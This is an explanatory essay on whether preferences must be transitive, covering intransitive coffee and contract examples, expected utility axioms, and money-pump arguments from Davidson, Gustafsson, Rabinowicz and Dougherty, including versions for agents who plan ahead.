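# Money-pump arguments for transitive preferences, and expected value as a reply to intransitivity

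## What does it mean for preferences to be transitive?

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices should fit together. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, in most cases a person. One of the theory's basic requirements is that preferences be transitive, which means that an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, should also rank X at least as high as Z. Philosophers and economists have argued over this requirement for decades, though it can look too obvious to need a defence. The most famous argument for it is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent with circular preferences to pay for something it could have kept for free. Some doubts about the requirement come from contests in which each option beats the next in a circle, such as games with certain unusual dice.

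### Strict preference and indifference

A preference is somebody's comparison of two options. It concerns value, which separates it from a plain matter of fact, and it belongs to an agent, which separates it from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) draws both lines.)

Theorists usually start from the relation "ranks at least as high as" and use it to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if she ranks X at least as high as Y and does not rank Y at least as high as X. She is indifferent between them if she ranks each at least as high as the other. In a pairwise choice, where X and Y are the only options, an agent who strictly prefers X takes X. An agent who is indifferent may take either, so a single choice of X does not show whether she strictly prefers X or is indifferent.

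A third possibility is that someone can't compare an apple with an orange, so she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the fullest recent defence of the money pump, calls this a preferential gap and uses small changes to distinguish it from indifference. Making the apple slightly worse should make her prefer the orange if she is indifferent, but if she has a gap, she still can't compare them after a small enough worsening.

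Whether such gaps exist depends partly on how preference is defined. Some economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. Since an agent facing two options must end up with one of them, this definition rules out gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. This definition is more useful here because it lets us ask whether the judgment is reasonable.

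### Three cups of coffee

Three cups of coffee differ only in their sugar. Cup A has one lump, cup B has two and cup C has three. In Gustafsson's version of the example, the drinker can taste the difference between A and C, but not between A and B or between B and C. She has a sweet tooth, so she prefers C to A. Where she can't taste a difference, she prefers the cup with less sugar, to keep her intake down.

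She therefore strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Strict preferences that run in a circle like this are called a cycle, and they violate transitivity. She ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, so transitivity requires her to rank A at least as high as C. But she strictly prefers C to A, which by definition means she does not rank A at least as high as C.

The example is awkward because none of the three preferences looks foolish by itself. Health decides two of the comparisons and taste decides the other. Some philosophers think this kind of switch can be legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory gives the example of an agent comparing cars in pairs. Speed may be the most salient feature in one comparison, safety in another, and beauty in the third. Larry Temkin, among others, sees no reason why her preferences should then be transitive.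 John Broome disagrees, because he takes transitivity to be part of what "better than" means. On his view, the desirability of a fully described option can't vary merely with what it is compared with. If the comparison changes something that matters to the agent, that change belongs in the description of the option.

On Broome's view, the coffee drinker would have to decide what each cup is worth to her, counting both sugar and sweetness, regardless of which other cup it is compared with. Once she has done that, her preferences no longer form a cycle. Temkin's side can reply that this assumes the point in dispute, that each cup has its own value that stays the same from one comparison to the next. An appeal to the meaning of "better" is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that assumption. This is one reason the money pump, which appeals to losses instead, has attracted so much attention.

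Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose the drinker stops worrying about her sugar intake and cares only about taste. She is now indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but she still prefers C to A. That is her only strict preference, so it can't form a cycle. But her preferences are intransitive, because she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, yet doesn't rank A at least as high as C.

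This sort of failure is hard to dismiss as a quirk, since it arises from the ordinary limits of the senses. Luce (1956) developed a theory of it in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. His example, quoted in Suzuki (2010), *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, has 401 cups of coffee, whose sweetness rises from one cube of sugar to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups because he can't taste the difference. If his indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but he prefers one cube to five.

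In a mixed pattern, between the full cycle and the single strict preference, an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A. For three options and an agent with no gaps in their preferences, these three patterns are the only ways to violate transitivity. They don't all expose the agent to money pumps to the same degree. Someone who prefers C to A has a reason to trade A for C, whereas someone who is indifferent has no such reason and may decline.

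### Lotteries, expected value and expected utility

So far the agent has known exactly what she would get. Much of the dispute over transitivity concerns options whose results depend on chance. A lottery, in the decision theorist's sense, is an option that pays various amounts with stated probabilities. Its expected value is the average payout, with each amount weighted by its probability. One of the gambles that Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, offered to students paid $4.50 with a chance of 12 in 24 and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is

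12/24 × $4.50 + 12/24 × $0 = $2.25.

Expected value counts every dollar the same, but people often value some dollars more than others. A 50% chance of $3 million has an expected value of $1.5 million, yet many sensible people would rather have $1 million for certain. To allow for such preferences, decision theorists use expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much the agent values each outcome. These values, called utilities, need not be proportional to the amount of money.

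It may seem mysterious where such numbers could come from. The standard method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, reads them off the agent's preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a choice of holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. Now look for the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that you rank equally with Bangkok for certain. If it is the one with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, its expected utility is

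3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4,

and so Bangkok's utility is 3/4 as well. The end points are arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4, which is again three quarters of the way up.

The relative distances between the numbers are not arbitrary, though, because the order of the outcomes alone doesn't determine which lottery has the higher average. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If the top outcome is renumbered from 5 to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second lottery now has the higher average, 5.

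Expected utility theory is the view that a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. If an agent's preferences over lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes satisfy four axioms, then there is some assignment of utilities on which she ranks those lotteries by expected utility. Gustafsson gives an everyday example of a violation of each axiom.

1. Completeness: the agent ranks any two options, either one above the other or both equally. (The person who can't compare the apple with the orange violates this.)
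2. Transitivity: if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z. (Both coffee drinkers violate it.)
3. Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she still prefers X when both are diluted with the same chance of some other option.
4. Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z ranks above Y and some other lottery between them ranks below it. (Somebody who prefers two candy bars to one, but would accept no risk of sudden death for the extra bar, however tiny, violates this.)

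The case against independence uses two preferences that both sound reasonable. Suppose you prefer $1 million for sure to a half chance of $3 million, because you don't want to risk getting nothing. You also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now you might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. But the second pair of lotteries is just the first pair with a two-thirds chance of playing and a one-third chance of getting nothing. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be more than half that of $3 million, and the second requires it to be less than half, so no utilities satisfy both.

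Transitivity is therefore only one of the four axioms of expected utility theory, and a successful argument for it would leave the other three to defend. Ranking lotteries by expected value requires all four axioms and the further assumption that each additional dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last.

### Beating and being preferred

In rock-paper-scissors, the relation "beats" is not transitive, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. This failure of transitivity is harmless, but it is a feature of the game's rules rather than of anyone's preferences, and it holds whether or not anybody cares who wins.

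A rock-paper-scissors player who wants to win has transitive preferences among the throws, although her ranking depends on what she believes about her opponent. If she expects him to pick each throw with equal probability, then rock, paper and scissors each give her equal chances of winning, drawing and losing, so she is indifferent between them. If she knows that he will throw scissors, she ranks rock first (it wins), scissors second (it draws) and paper last (it loses). If she knows that he will throw paper, she ranks scissors first, then paper, then rock.

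When options beat one another in a circle, a cycle of preferences follows only if we also assume that the agent prefers X to Y whenever X beats Y. People may have such preferences. Gustafsson mentions in passing that someone who prefers whichever die is more likely to win will have cyclic preferences, given the right kind of dice. But this assumption is about the agent, so facts about the dice can't establish it. Preferences can also be cyclic when the options don't compete, as with cups of coffee.

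### One number for each option

Transitivity is useful to economists and psychologists because it makes preferences simpler to describe. Ten options make 45 pairs, and a description of someone's preferences might need a separate entry for each pair. If the preferences are transitive and complete, ten numbers are enough, one for each option, assigned so that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when X's number is at least as large as Y's.

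Such numbers always exist when there are finitely many options and the preferences are complete and transitive. One way to find them is to count, for each option, the options that the agent does not prefer to it, including the option itself. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C gets 3, 2 and 1. Tversky notes that transitivity also suffices when the options are countably infinite, meaning that one could list them one after another.

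Without transitivity, no numbers can represent the preferences. For the coffee drinker with the full cycle, A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's, which would make A's number larger than itself. The counting recipe gives all three cups a 2, as if she ranked them equally. Donald Davidson compared preference to length, asking what it would mean to measure length with a number at all if "longer than" were not transitive. He concluded that we have to interpret "preferred to" so that it comes out transitive. His point about measurement is hard to fault, but it is weaker as an argument that cyclic preferences are irrational, because a critic can answer that some preferences can't be measured that way.

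Numbers can still represent the preferences of the drinker who cares only about taste if she strictly prefers one cup to another only when their numbers differ by more than some threshold. Luce borrowed this idea from the study of perception, where the threshold is called a "just noticeable difference". If the cups are assigned 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and the threshold is 1, neighbouring cups differ by too little to matter, but the three-lump cup is preferred to the one-lump cup, as her preferences require. Suzuki sets out the general theorem, which Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved for finite sets of options.

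No threshold can make a single numerical scale fit the full cycle. Each cup's number would have to exceed the next cup's by more than the threshold, so the numbers would fall at every step around the cycle, and A's number would have to be smaller than itself. A theorist who meets such a cycle has to either give up the single scale or show that something is wrong with the preferences.

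## How does a money pump exploit cyclic preferences?

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) published the earliest money pump, a story about academic hiring, in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with inspiring it. Gustafsson opens his book with a retelling that makes the mechanism easier to follow.

### Three contracts

In 1955, a dean has three contracts to offer a candidate. Contract A is for a full professorship with a salary of $5,000, contract B for an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C for an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B because the higher rank is worth more to him than an extra $500. He prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank.

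The dean has already offered the candidate A. The dean now hints that he could offer C instead, and the candidate slips him $20 and gets C. For another $20 the dean replaces C with B, and for a third $20 he replaces B with A. The candidate has his original contract back but has lost $60. Since the candidate still prefers C to A, the dean can start again.

In the 1955 version, a department head charges a Mr. S. $25 to move from job C to job B, then another $25 to move from B to A. He then calls Mr. S. back to point out that he would rather have C. The story ends there, but a third payment would leave Mr. S. with C again and $75 poorer. Gustafsson doubts that the story was meant to show exploitation. Just before it, the paper argues that Mr. S. can't choose rationally among the jobs, because whichever he takes, he prefers another. The story may have been meant only to illustrate the regret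 that would follow any choice. The name "money pump" came later, and Gustafsson traces it to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

The exploiter can charge for just one swap in the cycle. The candidate could trade A for C and C for B for free, then pay to trade B for A. He would end up with A⁻, which is A with a little less money, when he could have kept A by refusing every offer. Paying even a small fee for this looks irrational.

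### What the simple pump depends on

The dean's scheme counts against the candidate's preferences only on these assumptions:

1. The candidate will pay some small fee to get what he strictly prefers. (This is the willingness-to-pay premise.)
2. His preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last.
3. He judges each offer on its own, as if it were the only choice he would ever make.
4. The dean knows nothing about the coming offers that the candidate doesn't know.

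Without the premise that the agent is willing to pay for what she prefers, the candidate could keep swapping contracts and lose nothing, so the dean couldn't exploit the cycle. Gustafsson defends the premise by arguing that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, and a fee can be small enough to fall within that margin. If even the smallest coin is worth more than the margin, the exploiter can charge a small chance of losing the coin. The exploiter then profits only some of the time, but still risks nothing. The fee can be anything the agent would rather keep. It need not be money, and if she doesn't care about money, giving it away isn't irrational.

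The second assumption, stable preferences, matters because people who change their minds can also pay to get back what they once had. Suppose a woman sells her piano, misses it, and buys it back for more than she got. Her preferences may have been transitive at every moment, so the loss doesn't show that they were cyclic. Davidson and colleagues noted that Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, so each could come from an orderly ranking that he held only briefly. They therefore preferred to treat a preference as a lasting disposition, with choices as evidence for it. If Mr. S. turned out to have changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices, they would reconsider their verdict that his preferences were irrational.

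A change in preferences can also stop the pump. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, assume that an agent who has exchanged A for C still prefers B to C. If the candidate comes to prefer C to B once he has C, he will refuse to swap it for B. Several critics have objected that rational people may revise their preferences in this way. They may, but Gustafsson replies that if the candidate has to give up his cyclic preferences to protect his money, the argument against them has succeeded.

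The remaining two assumptions, that the candidate judges each offer on its own and that the dean knows no more than he does, are hard to reconcile. A dealer who recognises a valuable painting can buy it cheaply from an owner who doesn't, even if the owner's preferences are flawless. So the candidate's loss is evidence against his preferences only if he knows from the start which offers the dean will make. But then it is odd for him to judge each offer as though no others were coming, since he could see where the swaps lead and stop. Gustafsson concedes that the simple pump isn't very convincing for this reason, and he relies on more elaborate pumps for agents who plan ahead.

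The pump also requires the agent to end up with the same option they gave up. In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. On Broome's view, the cowardice belongs in the description of the option. Staying at home when he could be climbing is then a different option from staying at home when he could visit Rome, and Maurice's preferences are transitive.

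We can't explain away every cycle like this. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, repeats Broome's warning that a ban on cycles would forbid nothing if an option counted as a new one whenever its alternatives changed. Gustafsson therefore splits an option in two only where a rational person could care about the difference. Maurice may care about cowardice, but he has no reason to value an evening at home differently merely because the alternative was Rome. The pump thus depends on both the pattern of the preferences and a view about what it is reasonable to care about.

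### A warning or a contradiction

The obvious practical lesson of the dean's story is to avoid cyclic preferences because they could cost you money. The strength of this argument depends on how many such deans there are, and there can't be many. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of meeting one and losing $60 loses $60/1,000,000 on average, or less than a hundredth of a cent, so reforming her preferences would hardly be worth her while. She might also recognise the dean and refuse to deal with him. Derek Parfit pointed out that cyclic preferences may also have good effects, which a practical argument would have to weigh against the losses.

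The more ambitious reading treats the loss as a symptom of irrationality. David Lewis gave an influential statement of this view for a related argument, the Dutch book, in which someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability accepts a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In a passage that Levy quotes, Lewis grants that there "aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can refuse their bets. He objects that the person holds two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the same transaction, which he considers irrational whether or not holding them is risky.

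The same diagnosis seems to fit the candidate. He would refuse if the dean proposed to take $60 from him and leave him with contract A, but he agrees when the dean divides the same exchange into three swaps. He therefore appears to value one exchange in two contradictory ways, whether or not anyone ever offers him the swaps.

Gustafsson answers the objection that exploiters are rare with the principle that there is no "rational luck". Whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. If her preferences would force her to choose irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. This seems right for beliefs. A man who thinks that Oslo is north of Rome and that Rome is north of Oslo is confused even if he never travels. So the rarity of exploiters undermines the practical warning that people with cyclic preferences will lose money, but it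 does little to answer the charge that such preferences are inconsistent.

That charge also has a weakness. Lewis speaks of expected values, and values add up. If three swaps are each worth more than nothing, so is the whole exchange, and anyone who approves each swap but rejects the whole contradicts himself. But nobody can assign such values to a full cycle. The candidate can say that he prefers each new contract to the one it replaces and that he never claimed anything about the sum. To show that he contradicts himself, we would have to add the premise that anyone who approves every step must approve the whole, and a person who doubts transitivity is likely to doubt that too.

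Gustafsson's argument rests on a plainer premise, that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. This premise doesn't presuppose transitivity and is hard to reject. But the argument then depends on whether the agent actually ends up with the loss, so the details of the offers matter a great deal.

Gustafsson also tried doing without the dean in a 2013 paper, where he imagined Mr. S. choosing once from all three jobs. Whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another, much as Davidson and his colleagues had said. Levy answers that preferences between pairs don't determine what somebody prefers when all three options are available. Mr. S. might treat the larger choice as a new situation, or pick at random, and be content with the result. If Levy is right, the version without an exploiter doesn't by itself show that the preferences are defective.

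### From cycles to other failures of transitivity

Even a sound argument against cyclic preferences would not establish transitivity. Suppose the candidate still prefers A to B and B to C, but now thinks the extra $1,000 exactly makes up for the difference in rank between A and C, so he is indifferent between them. His preferences are still intransitive, but he may decline the dean's offer to replace A with C, in which case the pump never starts.

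Davidson and colleagues claim that a man who is indifferent between neighbouring options, such as the cups in Luce's row of 401, will exchange the first for the last through a series of swaps, which is inconsistent with his belief that the first is better. But an indifferent person can refuse a swap, so the drinker can stop at any cup. To make sure he reaches the last one, an exploiter has to give him a reason to accept each swap.

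#### Breaking the tie with a small fee

One way to do this is to make A slightly worse. The candidate prefers A to B by some margin, so by the willingness-to-pay premise he still prefers some A⁻, perhaps A less $20, to B. He was indifferent between A and C, and A⁻ is worse than A, so presumably he prefers C to A⁻. He therefore prefers A⁻ to B, B to C, and C to A⁻, which is a full cycle. If he starts with A⁻, the dean can lead him to C, then to B, and then back to A⁻ for a further small fee.

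The method also works when only one of the three preferences is strict. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste strictly prefers C (three lumps) to A (one lump), but has no other strict preference. Suppose she would pay up to five cents to have C rather than A, and takes the cheaper cup when she can't taste a difference. She starts with A. A café owner sells her C in exchange for A and four cents. He then offers to swap C for B and refund two cents, and she accepts because B and C taste the same to her. He then offers to swap B for A and refund one cent, and she accepts because A and B taste the same to her. She has paid four cents and got three back, so she has the cup she started with and one cent less.

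To break the tie, we assume that an agent who is indifferent between X and Y prefers X to a slightly worse version of Y. This is easy to accept for the coffee drinker, who cares only about taste and price. But it is a special case of transitivity. X ranks as high as Y, and Y ranks above its worse version, so X must rank above the worse version too. Anyone who uses this step to argue for transitivity therefore seems to assume part of the conclusion.

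Gustafsson illustrates this worry with a traveller who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston. She remains indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1, although she prefers a free trip to Boston to the same trip for $1. The dollar doesn't change her attitude because the two cities are too different for so fine a comparison. Her attitude resembles a preferential gap, and Gustafsson replies that she would therefore be vulnerable to a separate pump that he constructs against agents with gaps. That reply may succeed, but it needs further assumptions about how an agent should act now when she could rationally choose either way later. The argument from a small fee is thus more convincing against the coffee drinker than against the traveller.

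#### Three lotteries on one wheel

Gustafsson's other repair, which he first proposed in 2010, leaves the options as they are and puts them into lotteries. Suppose a single spin of a wheel, which can stop on red, blue or green, settles all three of these lotteries:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A | B | C |
| Lottery 2 | B | C | A |
| Lottery 3 | C | A | B |

Because the lotteries share one spin, the candidate can compare them colour by colour. On red, Lottery 1 gives him A where Lottery 2 gives him B, and he prefers A. On blue, it gives him B instead of C, and he prefers B. On green, it gives him C instead of A, and he is indifferent between them. So Lottery 1 is never worse for him than Lottery 2 and is sometimes better.

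The next assumption is a dominance principle, on which an agent should prefer one lottery to another if she ranks its result at least as high in every event, and higher in some event with positive probability. The candidate should then prefer Lottery 1 to Lottery 2. He should also prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 3, since he gains on red and green and breaks even on blue, and Lottery 3 to Lottery 1, since he gains on blue and green and breaks even on red. His preferences among the lotteries form a full cycle, although his preferences among the contracts did not. The dean can trade him from Lottery 1 to Lottery 3, then to Lottery 2, and charge him to return to Lottery 1.

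Appealing to the dominance principle avoids the suspicion of circularity, at least against the usual counterexamples. The traveller who ignores a dollar's difference between Austin and Boston can still accept the principle. Gustafsson acknowledges that it may seem to assume part of the independence axiom, which he defends later in the book with the help of transitivity. Using a small fee instead avoids this problem.

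A defender of intransitive preferences might still reject the dominance principle. If the three colours are equally likely, each lottery gives a one-third chance of A, of B and of C. Someone who looks only at prizes and probabilities would therefore rank all three lotteries equally, contrary to the principle. But she would then have to be indifferent between two lotteries even when one gives her a prize she ranks at least as high whichever colour comes up, and a prize she prefers for some colours, which is a real drawback of keeping her intransitive preferences.

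Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle but doubts that one can always find a suitable table. His milder objection is that the agent may be certain that the wheel won't stop on red, even if the theorist announces that it can stop on any colour. The coffee drinker's only strict preference is for C over A, so each comparison between lotteries depends on a single colour, and ruling out red breaks the cycle. The candidate has two strict preferences, so each of his comparisons depends on two colours, and his cycle would remain if he ruled out one. In any case, Gustafsson needs only a possible situation in which the agent believes that all three colours have a chance.

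Mongin's deeper objection is that preferences among the options may depend on the event that settles the lottery. He describes a rock climber who must compare Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061), and who doesn't know how fit he will be in a year. He will find all three climbs equally dull if his fitness is excellent and equally horrendous if it is mediocre. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if his fitness is fair, and even then he will be indifferent between mountains of similar height. If the theorist uses the three levels of fitness in place of the three colours, the climber has a strict preference in only one column of the table, which isn't enough for a cycle because a cycle requires one in each of the three comparisons.

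Mongin argues that going back to the wheel doesn't help, even if the climber has no feelings about colours, because the climber would still be uncertain about his fitness. Pairing each colour with each level of fitness gives nine cases, and the climber's preferences differ across the three cases for each colour. Mongin concludes that no colour corresponds to definite preferences.

This objection seems weak against the climber. If his present ranking already takes his uncertain fitness into account, as Mongin allows it might, then a spin that tells him nothing about his fitness should leave the ranking unchanged whether it lands on red, blue or green, and the table would work as before. The objection is stronger against someone whose preferences change with whatever event the theorist picks, such as Mongin's other example, an agent superstitious about colours. Mongin accordingly concludes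 only that Gustafsson's extension is valid but restricted in scope, and so doesn't yet rule out every intransitive pattern for every agent.

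## Can an agent with cyclic preferences escape by planning ahead?

The dean made his $60 because the candidate treated every offer as if no other would follow. Suppose instead that the candidate knows the whole schedule in advance. The dean will offer him C for A, then B for C, both free, and finally A for B at a price of $20. The candidate still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. He would pay $20 to have A rather than B, and he prefers C to A⁻ (A minus the $20).

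Knowing the schedule won't help him unless he also thinks about his own later choices. He might consider the four possible outcomes (A, A⁻, B and C), rule out A⁻ because it is just A with less money, and settle on B. So he makes the first two swaps and gets B. When the dean makes his last offer, the candidate pays and ends up with A⁻, because he prefers it to B. Gustafsson calls this naive choice, since the candidate picked a sensible plan without asking whether he would follow it.

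### Working back from the last offer

An agent who uses backward induction works out what he would choose at each later step, then uses that to decide what to do now. The candidate therefore starts with the last step in the schedule.

1. At the third offer he would hold B. He prefers A⁻ to B, so he would pay.
2. At the second offer he would hold C. Swapping it for B would lead him on to A⁻, so he would really be choosing between A⁻ and C. He prefers C and would keep it.
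3. At the first offer he holds A. Swapping it leads to C and no further. He prefers C to A, so he swaps.

He ends up with C and has paid nothing. Frederic Schick raised this sort of objection in 1986. In his version, which Dougherty (2014) quotes in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, the agent sees what is coming and rejects the offer. The dean earns nothing in either case, but a candidate who uses backward induction accepts one swap first and leaves with a contract he likes better than his original one.

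But the candidate gets away only because the dean gives up after a refusal.

### A dean who asks again

In 2000 Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump with a more persistent exploiter. In the dean's version, he makes exactly three offers, each based on what the candidate holds at the time. He offers C to a candidate who holds A, B to one who holds C, and A for $20 to one who holds B. A candidate who refuses an offer therefore gets it again if any offers remain.

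The table gives the contract that the candidate would finish with from each position, if he uses backward induction:

| Offers left | He holds A | He holds C | He holds B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | C | B | A⁻ |
| Two | B | A⁻ | – |
| Three | A⁻ | – | – |

With one offer left, he accepts whatever it is. If he holds C with two offers left, swapping it for B means he finishes with A⁻, and keeping it means he finishes with B. He prefers A⁻ to B, so he swaps. If he holds A with two offers left, swapping leads to B and refusing leads to C, so he swaps again. At the start, accepting therefore leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to B, so he accepts. He ends up accepting all three offers and paying $20 to get back the contract he started with.

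This calculation assumes that the candidate would choose rationally at every point, including points he could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson shows that the result can change without this assumption. Suppose the candidate believes that if he accepted the first offer and refused the second, he would also refuse the third and keep C, even though he prefers B. If he accepted the first offer, he would then face a choice between A⁻ and C at the second, and he would choose C. Refusing the first offer still leads to B. He prefers B to C, so he refuses the first offer and ends up with B without paying.

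The agent has predicted that he would act irrationally, but only after accepting the first offer, which would now be a mistake. People who have just made a mistake have some reason to doubt their judgement, and it is implausible that rationality requires them to keep trusting it.

Rabinowicz thought that his pump was too short for this worry to arise, because the agent could have evidence of an earlier mistake only at the last offer, when she has no later choices to predict. But Dougherty points out that an agent who refuses the first offer has already departed from backward induction, with two offers still to come. Rabinowicz could answer that one refusal looks like an isolated error and needn't shake an agent's firm confidence in her own rationality. That may be true of many people, but the answer doesn't cover anyone whose confidence was weak to begin with. And to stay confident after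 two refusals, an agent would have to treat both as coincidence.

### Paying at the first step

*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, avoids this problem with what Gustafsson's book calls the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate again starts with A and the dean again has up to three offers, but accepting any of them now ends their dealings. The dean first offers to leave the candidate alone for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to trade him B for A. If he refuses again, the dean offers to trade him C for A.

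At the last offer the candidate would take C, since he prefers it to A. At the second offer, refusing B therefore means getting C, so he would take B. At the first offer, refusing to pay therefore means getting B. He would rather have A less $20 than B, so he pays. The dean gains $20, and the candidate ends up with A, which he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

The reasoning so far still involves offers that the candidate would reach only by making a mistake. But the recommended choice at each point ends the dealings, so Gustafsson can get the same result from a weaker assumption. He assumes only that the candidate stays rational, and keeps trusting his own rationality, as long as he has made no mistake. The proof runs as follows.

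Suppose the candidate could reach the last offer without making a mistake. He would take C there, and he would know this at the second offer. Refusing B at the second offer would then be a mistake, because he prefers B to C. So he can't reach the last offer without making a mistake.

Now suppose he could reach the second offer without a mistake. Refusing that offer must be a mistake, since he can't reach the last offer without one. So he would take B, and he would know this at the first offer. But he prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing to pay at the first offer would be a mistake. He therefore can't reach the second offer without a mistake either, and his only rational choice is to pay at once.

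The excuse that worked against the repeated offers fails here. To keep A for free, the candidate would have to predict that he would turn down C at the last offer, although he prefers it to A. If he predicted this, refusing the first two offers would be sensible. He would then reach the last offer without having made a mistake, so he would have no reason to expect an irrational choice.

A longer cycle doesn't protect the agent. Suppose the cycle has ten options. The exploiter first asks for a fee to go away. If she refuses, he offers her the other nine options in order, each of which she prefers to the next. She prefers the last of the nine to what she holds, so the same reasoning leads her to pay the fee.

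Gustafsson also describes a ruinous version, in which the agent pays over $1,000,000 to keep what she has. It can be built by adding rounds of offers before the dean asks for his $20. In one such round, the dean first offers to go away for $40, then offers B less $20, then C less $20. If the candidate refuses all three, he expects to finish with A less $20. He prefers C less $20 to that, B less $20 to C less $20, and A less $40 to B less $20, so he pays the $40 at the start. Each further round adds another $20 to what he pays. This works only if his preferences stay cyclic however much he has lost. A man on $5,000 a year would surely care less about rank, and more about salary, long before he had lost a million dollars, but the argument against his preferences requires only that he lose the first $20.

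### Three pints of ice cream

Dougherty's own pump does not rely on backward induction. Jones prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to strawberry, and strawberry to vanilla, so she has the candidate's cycle with vanilla as A, chocolate as B and strawberry as C. She owns one pint of each. An ice-cream seller tells her that he will offer three trades: a pint of strawberry for her vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Because she already has all three flavours, she can make each trade whether or not she makes the others.

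Here is what her first decision changes, for each way she might act later:

| Her later trades | If she refuses the first trade | If she accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee |
| Accepts only the second | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less the fee |
| Accepts only the third | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less the fee |
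| Refuses both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less the fee |

In every row, accepting gives her one more pint of strawberry and one fewer of vanilla, and costs her the fee. She prefers strawberry to vanilla even at that price, so she should accept the trade, whatever she does later. The same reasoning applies to the second and third trades. She accepts all three and finishes with one pint of each flavour, as she began, except that she has paid the fee. She doesn't have to predict her later choices, so it doesn't matter whether she trusts herself to make them well.

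This pump works against fewer agents, though, because Dougherty assumes that Jones ranks the flavours the same way however much ice cream she has. He admits that it doesn't work against Smith, whose preferences are cyclic when she has one pint but transitive when she has two or more. It also doesn't work against the candidate, who can hold only one job at a time.

Dougherty also has to assume that Jones's decisions don't affect one another. If refusing the first trade would cause her to refuse the others, and accepting it would cause her to accept them, she should compare the top right of the table with the bottom left, and she would keep her three pints and her money. Dougherty thinks the assumption is safe for an agent who has stable preferences and chooses only according to them. But an agent who sticks to a plan doesn't choose each trade that way, so his pump is not an independent reply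 to someone who believes in sticking to plans.

### Could he have kept A?

In the upfront pump, the candidate seems to make the best of a bad situation. He can't force his later self to turn down B, so one might object that keeping A for free wasn't an option at the first step, and that his payment doesn't show that he is irrational.

Gustafsson accepts that the payment seems rational given the candidate's preferences. He criticises the preferences themselves, because they are the only reason the candidate can't count on himself to refuse. Similarly, a man might pay a neighbour to look after his whisky because he knows he would otherwise finish the bottle tonight. He may be wise to pay, but his need to do so suggests that something is wrong.

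The comparison is imperfect because the drinker considers finishing the bottle a lapse, whereas the candidate would take B in good conscience. Still, nothing outside the candidate stops him from refusing three times. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if the agent could intentionally carry it out, and by that standard the candidate could have kept A.

#### Avoiding the trap

Arif Ahmed proposed a different escape in 2017, called self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids, whenever he can, any option that might lead through rational choices to a result he wouldn't have picked from the full menu. The candidate wouldn't pick A⁻ from a menu that also had A on it, so he refuses to pay the dean. He then takes B and loses no money.

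Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof for the upfront pump applies to this candidate too. The agent knows that refusing will get him B, he prefers A⁻ to B, and the rule gives him no reason to doubt either point.

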